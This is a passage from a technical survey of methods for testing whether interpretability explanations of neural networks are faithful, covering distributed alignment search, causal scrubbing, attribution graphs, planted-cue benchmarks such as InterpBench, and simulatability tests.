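A variable may not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "$p$ and $q$" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose that $h_1$ stands for $p$ and $h_2$ for $q$. Start with $p = 0$, $q = 1$, and take $h_1$ from the run with $p = 1$, $q = 1$. The algorithm now has two true values and predicts "true", but the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". The hypothesis fails only because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that equal $p$ and $q$ exactly, and swaps along those coordinates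 always succeed.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent. Researchers freeze the network and train only the rotation, so that swapping the chosen coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

One test of distributed alignment search (DAS) used a small network that takes four objects and decides whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, that is, whether both pairs match or both differ. For the algorithm that computes the two equalities first, DAS reached an accuracy of 100 percent, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached 60 percent. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object stayed close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

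In a BERT model whose task depended on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", DAS found coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for this relation. But the model had apparently stored the two words instead, because the researchers could split the coordinates into one group that encoded the first word and another that encoded the second, with an accuracy of 97 to 98 percent. Copying both words also copies any relation between them, so the perfect score was misleading. The equality variable did not split in this way.

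### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions change a value and check whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, instead makes every replacement that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is true. For example, the adding network should still output 6 for (1, 2, 3) when the activations at $L$ are replaced with those for any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). If $L$ stored only the first number, $a$, the output would be 3 + 2 + 3 = 8.

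The full procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input at random.
2. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, draw a random input on which the feature it supposedly computes has the same value.
3. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, draw a random input without restriction.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference for its part, and repeat until the replacements reach the model's input.

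The researchers then compute the output from this mixture of activations and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffled}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{scrubbed}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffled}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error, and "shuffled" means the loss when the correct labels are in random order.

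Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They tested a basic hypothesis about what three attention heads compute, along with two more detailed claims about how the heads compute it. With one claim added to the basic hypothesis, the test recovered 88 percent of the model's performance. With the other claim added it recovered 84 percent, and with both, 72 percent. A single run under the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

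They also tested induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". A simple account, in which the head matches a single token before the one it copies, recovered 35 percent. An expanded account, in which the head matches three consecutive tokens and uses several additional routes, recovered 86 percent. The added routes evidently carried information that the model uses, but the resulting explanation is much more complicated.

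Scrubbing tests only which inputs are interchangeable for a given part of the network, so it cannot distinguish two features that always coincide in the data. It also does not penalise unnecessary detail. For example, if a hypothesis says that $L$ stores $a$ and $b$ separately, scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs that agree on both numbers, so a network that stored only their sum would pass. As with circuits, an incomplete hypothesis can look complete if it leaves out parts that hurt performance.

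In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, co-author Buck Shlegeris called its core contribution "negative results about interpretability". The team had got mediocre results on the indirect-object task and gave up interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that is not a toy. Another researcher replied that scrubbing had supported several explanations of toy models, including one of modular arithmetic. One of the researchers later admitted that the percentages are hard to interpret. Still, 35 percent is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the simple account of induction heads was nearly complete.

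### Can a learned direction create the effect?

DAS searches for directions in activation space that change the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that it can therefore find a direction that the network does not normally use. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then an output:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

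The input affects the output only through $h_3$, because the output doesn't depend on $h_1$ and $h_2$ is zero for every input. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced $h_3$. This happens because the patch uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs, which has no effect on the output, to activate the normally inactive $h_2$.

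They looked for this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the model has to pass on information about which name came first. They trained one direction to carry this information in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant, and another in the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. A reduction of 100 percent means the two names have equal logits on average.

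| What the patch copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its inactive component | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depended on a component that cannot influence the output by itself. Removing the corresponding component in the residual stream made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues regard the residual stream direction as a genuine finding. They concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. But they expect to find directions like the MLP one in every MLP between two parts that communicate, and they think it implausible that all of these MLPs contain cancelling signals.

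Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of DAS, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such directions facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. They also applied the test to $h_3$, the accepted direction in the toy network. Without its inactive component, $h_3$ keeps only 20 percent of its effect, moving the output from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject it too.

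That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their own experiments, moves the output all the way to 5, but so does rescaling what remains of the illusory direction. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to tell the two directions apart, and the dispute has to be settled with evidence from real models.

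Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction made GPT-2 predict the other name in only 4.2 percent of cases. They read this as a failure to find any structure, since DAS had reached about 85 percent in other work. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single part of a model can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own, because several parts often contribute to the same signal.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally how copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. If the approximation holds for the MLP above, the rest of the state had an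 opposite effect of about 55 percentage points.

Tanyel and Ayvaz use a film review as their running example. They measured how strongly the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred "terrible" to "great" as the next word. Copying one DAS direction just before the output moved this preference three times as far as replacing the entire review did. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it selects directions that overshoot. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Even the residual-stream direction in the table has an effect 17 points larger than that of copying the whole state, so the larger effect is not extra evidence for that direction. Researchers can check for the problem by also copying the whole state, which requires no training.

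### When several algorithms pass

A swap test can support incompatible algorithms even when it is run correctly. Suppose a network adds three numbers by storing them as $h = (a, b, c)$ and summing them at the end, without first computing $a + b$ or $b + c$. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates replaces $a + b$ with its value from another input and leaves $a - b$ unchanged. The output is always $a' + b' + c$, where primes mark the other input's numbers. This matches what we would see if the network first computed $a + b$, so that hypothesis scores 100 percent. By the same reasoning, so does the hypothesis that the network first computes $b + c$.

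*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that another 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues searched toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations that fit the same behaviour, even for random networks. The paper attributes this problem in causal methods mainly to redundant mechanisms, such as the backup heads in GPT-2. More targeted interventions can help, as when Geiger's team split the entailment variable into two words. The paper also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Its title refers to an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to emotional photographs in a dead salmon.

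Its more radical proposal is to stop looking for a single true algorithm and to treat an explanation as a simpler model used to answer a chosen set of questions about interventions. Two different algorithms could then both be acceptable. This is sensible for controlling a model, but it makes faithfulness depend on the questions chosen, much as fidelity depends on the inputs chosen.

The problem becomes far worse if the search is not limited to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm perfectly if the maps between activations and variables are unrestricted. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a complex enough map can compute any variable the algorithm needs, even if the network never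 does.

In their experiments, such maps reached 100 percent accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights. The maps also fitted the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. In the network that compares pairs of objects, DAS with rotations had worked best in the first layer, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps. However, as a language model's training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may be informative about the network even when the accuracy is not.

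Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Most researchers assume linear encoding, and according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. The lack of a counterexample is a reasonable defence of DAS as people normally use it, but researchers who search only for linear encodings are unlikely to find others. The adding network also shows that linear maps can support the wrong algorithm.

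### Sparse features and attribution graphs

The tests so far need a hypothesis to start from. A sparse autoencoder proposes the variables itself. It is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$f = \max(0,\; Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + d.$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, which penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many features. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it. The network may depend on the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, the part of $x$ that the features miss. A small error shows that the features preserve the information in $x$, but not that the network computes with those features. Sparse autoencoders can produce features that look interpretable even from networks with random weights.

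Researchers trace how features affect one another using transcoders, which approximate an MLP by computing its output from its input through sparse features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which a transcoder replaces each MLP and an error term adds back the difference between their outputs on a given prompt. The resulting local replacement model behaves exactly like the original on that prompt. An attribution graph then shows how much each feature contributes directly to later features and to the output. The study's graphs include up to 7,500 features before pruning.

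The error terms guarantee an exact match on one prompt, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness. If a transcoder always output zero, the error term would contain the MLP's entire output and the match would still be exact. The graph explains the computation only to the extent that its paths run through features rather than error terms.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that these graphs hold attention fixed, which leaves another gap. On the indirect-object task, such a graph could show a head copying "Mary" to the output, but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John", which is the main thing the circuit in GPT-2 explains.

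Anthropic's researchers, who developed these graphs for language models in 2025, use "mechanistic faithfulness" for whether the replacement model works in the same way as the original. Testing this requires making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. In one of their examples, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the features came from the replacement model, but the original model produced the new answer. The swap has the same logic as the one in the adding network. It is good evidence for this intermediate step but leaves most of the graph untested.

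*DifFRACT* (2026) tests many connections systematically, though in an image generator. For 86 target features, the researchers switched off other features one at a time in the original model and compared the effects with the influence the graph predicted. Testing the replacement model would have been pointless because the graph describes that model by construction. They judge the agreement comparable to that in an earlier, slightly different test of a language model.

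More than one graph may pass an intervention test for the same answer. Barez and colleagues list several known failures of sparse autoencoders, including features that split into narrower ones and features that change with the random seed. Two researchers could therefore train different sets of features on the same network, draw different graphs for the same answer, and confirm both by intervening on the network.

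## Tests on models whose workings are known in advance

In a known-answer test, researchers build a model or a dataset so that they know the true basis of each output beforehand, and then mark explanations right or wrong. This avoids a problem with intervention tests, where two attribution graphs of the same answer can both pass and researchers have no known answer to check them against.

### Transparent models

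The simplest test is to explain a model that people can already read. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, tested it on logistic regressions and decision trees trained on book and DVD reviews. The models were restricted so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. A logistic regression adds up a weight for each word, and a decision tree checks for one word after another, so anyone can list the words behind a given prediction. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words on average, for both kinds of model and both kinds of review. A rival method that removed words one at a time did poorly on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left a tree's output unchanged.

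The test was easy for LIME, though, because both LIME's explanations and logistic regression are linear. The only exception is the regression's last step, which turns the sum into a probability. The 90 percent also doesn't reflect how many words LIME named wrongly.

### Planting a cue in the data

With neural networks, researchers can plant a cue in the training data, but they have to make sure that the model uses it. If every positive review contained an extra word, a classifier could ignore that word and rely on "great" instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier set of dog and bird photographs whose backgrounds always matched the label. A model trained on it did well with the animals alone and also with the backgrounds alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal was not necessarily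 wrong. Their own procedure has four steps:

1. Break the link between text and label. Each label stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, and nothing in the original text predicts them.
2. Plant a cue that depends on the new label.
3. Train a model and measure its accuracy on new examples with the same cue. Without the cue, its expected accuracy could not exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50 percent here, so a model that reaches 97 percent must be using the cue.
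4. Apply the explanation method and measure how much of the total importance it gives to the cue.

The cue should also be visible in some form in the texts of both classes. If it appeared only in positive examples, a model could label a text negative because the cue was missing, and a highlight cannot mark a missing word.

Zhou and colleagues applied this procedure to beer reviews. They assigned random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97 percent accuracy, so nearly all of its attention should have gone to the articles if attention were a faithful explanation. The articles received 8.6 percent of the attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3 percent. Since a BiLSTM mixes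 information between words, the model could have used the articles while attending to neighbouring words.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. Those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12 percent of the attention on average, and the useless ones received about as much.

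Two-network rationales did much better. In the simple version, nearly all of them picked out the articles with almost perfect precision. In the harder version, they still consisted almost entirely of articles, but they left out some useful articles and included some useless ones, especially with the original design by Lei and colleagues. A rationale that includes useless articles is faithful by the usual standard, but a reader would wrongly conclude that those articles had influenced the label.

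### Rankings that depend on the model and the cue

When labels are random, the model can learn only the cue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, wanted a more realistic case, in which a model learns a real task and a shortcut together. They had noticed that, of four common methods applied to one film review, one ranked the word "eastwood" highest, two ranked it lowest and one put it in the middle.

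They kept the original training data and added 20 percent more examples. For each new example they took a random text, inserted special tokens that occur nowhere else, and set the label according to those tokens, whatever the text said. They used three kinds of cue:

- *Single token.* The token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- *Token in context.* #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
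- *Ordered pair.* Both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label. "This #0 movie is great. I #1 love it." would have label 0, or negative.

For the cues that need two tokens, they also inserted single special tokens into the original examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

To check that the models used the cues, the researchers built test sets in which every example contained one. Models trained with the cues were right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The cue tokens must therefore have determined the cue-trained models' predictions. The table shows precision on IMDB film reviews, meaning the share of an explanation's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue. Precision covers the top token for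 the single-token cue and the top two for the others.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

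When the cue is a single token, all four methods score perfectly on the LSTM (here a BiLSTM), so that case alone shows no difference between them. When the cue is an ordered pair, gradient times input does far better than the gradient's length on the LSTM but far worse on BERT. A method that always found one token of a two-token cue and missed the other would have a precision of 0.50.

Small changes to a method mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for each token is a vector, and averaging its entries instead of taking its length cut the precision for BERT's single-token cue from 0.99 to about 0.4. Integrated gradients scored 0.99 on that cue with the mask token as its baseline, 0.59 with the usual vector of zeros and 0.28 with a padding token. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but most of these are large.

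### From planted cues to natural behaviour

A planted cue is an unusually easy target because it decides the label completely. A classifier may combine weak evidence from dozens of words in an ordinary review, and a method that finds one decisive token may still be wrong about those words. In the table, the score for gradient times input fell from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context, with the same architecture and the same reviews. Natural behaviour differs from a planted token in many more ways than these two cues differ from each other, so a high score on planted cues may not carry over to it.

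In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) stayed closer to natural text, but could not be certain what the right explanation was. For their hybrid documents, they shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify each group. If the network labels a mixture of Yelp reviews positive, the word that the explanation method ranks highest should come from a positive review. In their other test, the network reads an unaltered sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The top-ranked word should then be the subject.

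The table shows how often each method's top word was in the right place, as a range across five networks (four for verbs). LIMSSE, the paper's variant of LIME, samples stretches of up to six consecutive words.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Layerwise relevance propagation | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
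| Length of the gradient | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 | 0.19–0.63 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE was usually the best method on the hybrid documents. On verbs it did about as well as always choosing the word just before the verb (0.66 to 0.67), because it cannot detect a connection longer than its samples. The gradient's length, which worked so well for BERT above, did no better than choosing a random word on Yelp. Both the networks and the problem were different here. A hybrid review contains evidence for both labels, and a length is never negative, so it cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it.

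Poerner and colleagues concede that their ground truth is imperfect. A positive review may contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural. They argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That holds only if the errors affect all methods equally, but a method that correctly reports a network's use of "few" would score lower on this example than one that always picks nouns.

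The most useful application of these tests may be the "dry run" that Zhou and colleagues recommend to developers before they analyse a real model. Someone who suspects that a medical classifier relies on hospital watermarks could train a similar network that has to use a watermark, and check whether the explanation method finds it. If the method misses the watermark, there is little reason to trust it when it finds none in the real model. Even if the method succeeds, the result is about a different network, as in ROAR.

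### Transformers compiled from programs

To test claims about circuits, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs have two main kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately and becomes an MLP. The other averages the values at selected positions and becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, so variables never overlap.

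One program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has two attention layers and two MLPs, but its first attention layer and its last MLP do nothing, so a circuit that includes either of them is wrong.

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones, and most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a map that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that they point in the same direction). The network seemed to represent target positions with a single number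 instead of a separate category for each. The original program still predicted nearly every output, but it no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

### InterpBench

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The training applies interchange interventions to the part of the network assigned to each variable, and penalises the network if its output differs from the program's.

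That alone leaves a loophole. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$ in one part and has two spare parts. The assigned part could compute $3x + 2$ correctly while the spare parts add $x$ and $-x$, which cancel. Every swap of the assigned part then gives the right result. But at $x = 1$, replacing the first spare part's value with its value for $x = 5$ changes the output from 5 to 9, so a part that is supposedly outside the circuit affects the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the spare parts during training and penalise any change in the output, adding the term

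$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\bigl(y_b,\; M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\bigr),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for input $b$, and $M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when the spare part $V$ takes its activation from input $s$. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on validation data.

They then tested five search methods on 16 of the models, measuring how well each distinguished the circuit's edges from the model's other edges. ACDC and EAP-IG did about equally well, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits researchers had found by hand, had found no clear difference between those two methods.

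Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, because a method that fails on such small models will not give faithful results on large ones. But they found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training had continued until the swaps were perfect. This may be why plain EAP, which relies on gradients, did badly, so its failure may not generalize to ordinary networks. The tie between ACDC and EAP-IG does not generalize to them, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found ACDC's circuits far better in four of its five models.

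The built-in circuits are also not exact under every ablation. With mean ablation, only the parts in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, other parts did too. The training allows parts outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which zero ablation probably removes.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

A known circuit can also be used to test the faithfulness score itself. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked how often the score ranks two circuits of equal size in the wrong order. They used 14 tasks, each with a reference circuit:

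- *Built-in circuits.* Ten tasks came from InterpBench, with circuits of 72 to 587 edges.
- *Circuits that researchers had found.* Four tasks came from language models trained in the usual way. They were the indirect-object task (963 edges), choosing an end year later than a start year (235 edges), completing the documentation of Python functions (24 edges) and predicting the letters of an acronym (8 attention heads).

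The found circuits may be wrong or incomplete. The one for Python documentation gave the full model's answer only 34 percent of the time.

The researchers altered each reference circuit by replacing some of its components, from just one up to 75 percent, with an equal number of others. They scored every circuit on 100 prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's, with the rest of the network ablated in one of three ways. They then measured each circuit's behaviour on 100 new prompts, usually as the share of answers that matched the full model's. For this second measurement, they always replaced the activations in the rest of the network with activations from other prompts, which is called resampling. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the worse behaviour has the better score.

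The table gives the misranking rates in percent, pooled over the tasks in each group. Its last two rows compare circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of subnetwork probing (Edge-SP) returned.

| Pairs compared | Reference circuit | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and altered circuit | Built in | 2.8 | 4.7 | 30.5 |
| Reference and altered circuit | Found | 4.9 | 16.5 | 25.1 |
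| Two altered circuits | Built in | 3.1 | 6.0 | 33.2 |
| Two altered circuits | Found | 5.7 | 15.5 | 32.1 |
| Two circuits from one search method | Built in | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.9 |
| Two circuits from one search method | Found | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

The rates for each search method also varied widely:

| Method | Built in: resampling | Built in: mean | Built in: zero | Found: resampling | Found: mean | Found: zero |
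|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Scores based on logit differences or probability differences also misranked pairs, so the problem is not specific to one formula.

Most of the errors under resampling were small. Among altered versions of the found circuits, the median misranked pair differed by one percentage point. Each prompt was run with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Differences this small between two sets of 100 prompts could easily be chance. If only losses of at least five points count, the rate for pairs of altered circuits falls to 0.7 percent under resampling in both groups, but stays above 20 percent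 under zero ablation. Misranking rates under resampling are higher for circuits returned by search methods, partly because those circuits are more similar in quality, but the average loss on the found tasks was at most two points.

The large errors under zero ablation are harder to dismiss. On one InterpBench task, the score misranked 129 of the 180 pairs that included the built-in circuit, and the circuits with the better scores matched 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers on average. However, the comparison favours resampling, because the behaviour used as the standard is also measured with resampling. InterpBench's circuits are also known to be inexact under zero ablation. The results are strong evidence against choosing circuits by their zero-ablation scores, but weaker evidence against faithfulness scores in general.

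Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion". Ablation changes the inputs that the circuit's parts receive, and this may affect one circuit more than another. To test this, they selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair of circuits, and in 96 cases at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough. The ranking can therefore depend on a few signals outside the circuit. These results would be stronger evidence for their explanation if the same search rarely overturned correct rankings.

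They also acknowledge that "better" here refers to behaviour, not mechanism. On another InterpBench task, a test of behaviour alone would have ranked the true, built-in circuit below the circuits that EAP-IG found, because the built-in circuit matched 97.8 percent of the full model's answers while the EAP-IG circuits averaged 100 percent.

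## Predicting the model's behaviour from the explanation

Known-answer tests need a specially built model or dataset, and circuit tests need access to a network's internal parts. A simulatability test needs only the model's outputs. An observer predicts what the model will output, once without the explanation and once with it, and the score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}.$$

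Suppose the film-review classifier that depends on an actor's name labels 100 new reviews. Without an explanation, an observer who expects the labels to follow the writer's opinion predicts 60 of them correctly. An observer who has read that the classifier depends on the actor's name predicts 95, a gain of 35 points. If the explanation names "great" and "love" instead, the observer might predict only 55, which is 5 points below the baseline. The baseline matters because people can often predict an accurate model's output by working out the right answer themselves.

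The observer can be a fixed rule, a person or another model.

### Rules that turn explanations into predictions

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested whether feature attributions can be used to predict a model's answers when its input text is changed. In one example, a model correctly answered yes when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients and DiffMask gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary" in the text, which suggests that the model compared them. But when the researchers replaced either or both with "romance", the model still answered yes. A third method, which scores pairs of words, gave these words little importance. Its explanation looked less plausible but led to the correct prediction that the answer would stay the same.

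Their rule adds up the importance an explanation gives to the words that will change, and predicts a different answer if the total exceeds a threshold. Across three question-answering settings, scores for pairs of words gave better predictions than scores for single words. One of their two measures uses the best possible threshold for each method, which nobody would know in advance for a new question.

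Written explanations need a different kind of rule. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) tests explanations of whether a sentence is true of a picture. Suppose a model rejects "A dog is asleep" for a picture of a cat, and explains that a cat is not a dog. The method changes the sentence to "A cat is asleep", which the model should now accept. If it doesn't, the method counts the explanation as unfaithful.

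This avoids training an observer, although a language model has to rewrite the sentences and sometimes makes mistakes. The method also assumes that the explanation gives a sufficient reason. If the cat in the picture is awake, the model should reject both sentences, so a true but incomplete explanation would fail the test.

### People as observers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two kinds of test with 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

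The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that students could not succeed at predicting the model's output by simply giving the right answer. They compared five methods: LIME, Anchors, a prototype method that shows the most similar known example, a decision-boundary method that shows edits that would change the output, and a composite of the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 2,166 responses. The first two columns group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

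| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on the census data and prototypes in the counterfactual test. Even if no explanation helped, 20 comparisons would produce about one such result by chance. But most estimates had margins of error of 8 to 12 points, so the study could easily have missed moderate benefits. The students' ratings of how well an explanation showed the model's reasons did not detectably predict whether they would get the next answer right.

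One failure shows why a low score is hard to interpret. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that label. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The Anchors rule could be correct and still not help students predict the new label, because it applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet". Some students also found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time they made their predictions in the forward test.

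### When the explanation gives away the answer

Hase and Bansal tested forward predictions on new inputs because an explanation can reveal the output it explains. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used a trained model as the observer in a forward test and showed it each test input together with its explanation. After 1,000 training examples, the observer was right 100 percent of the time with LIME, 93.7 percent with Anchors and 88.7 percent with no explanation. The order matches the students' results on the census data. However, LIME fits its coefficients to add up roughly to the model's output, so the perfect score may only mean that the observer learned to add them.

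Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this problem label leakage. In one of their examples, a model is asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It chooses "exhaustion" and explains that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. The observer can copy the answer from this explanation without learning anything else about the model. Hase, Zhang and colleagues used the language model T5 as the observer and counted an explanation as leaking if T5 could predict the output from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85 percent of human-written explanations leaked on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97 percent on e-SNLI. They do not consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good reason often implies the conclusion.

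Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score calculates the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averages the two:

$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\bigr).$$

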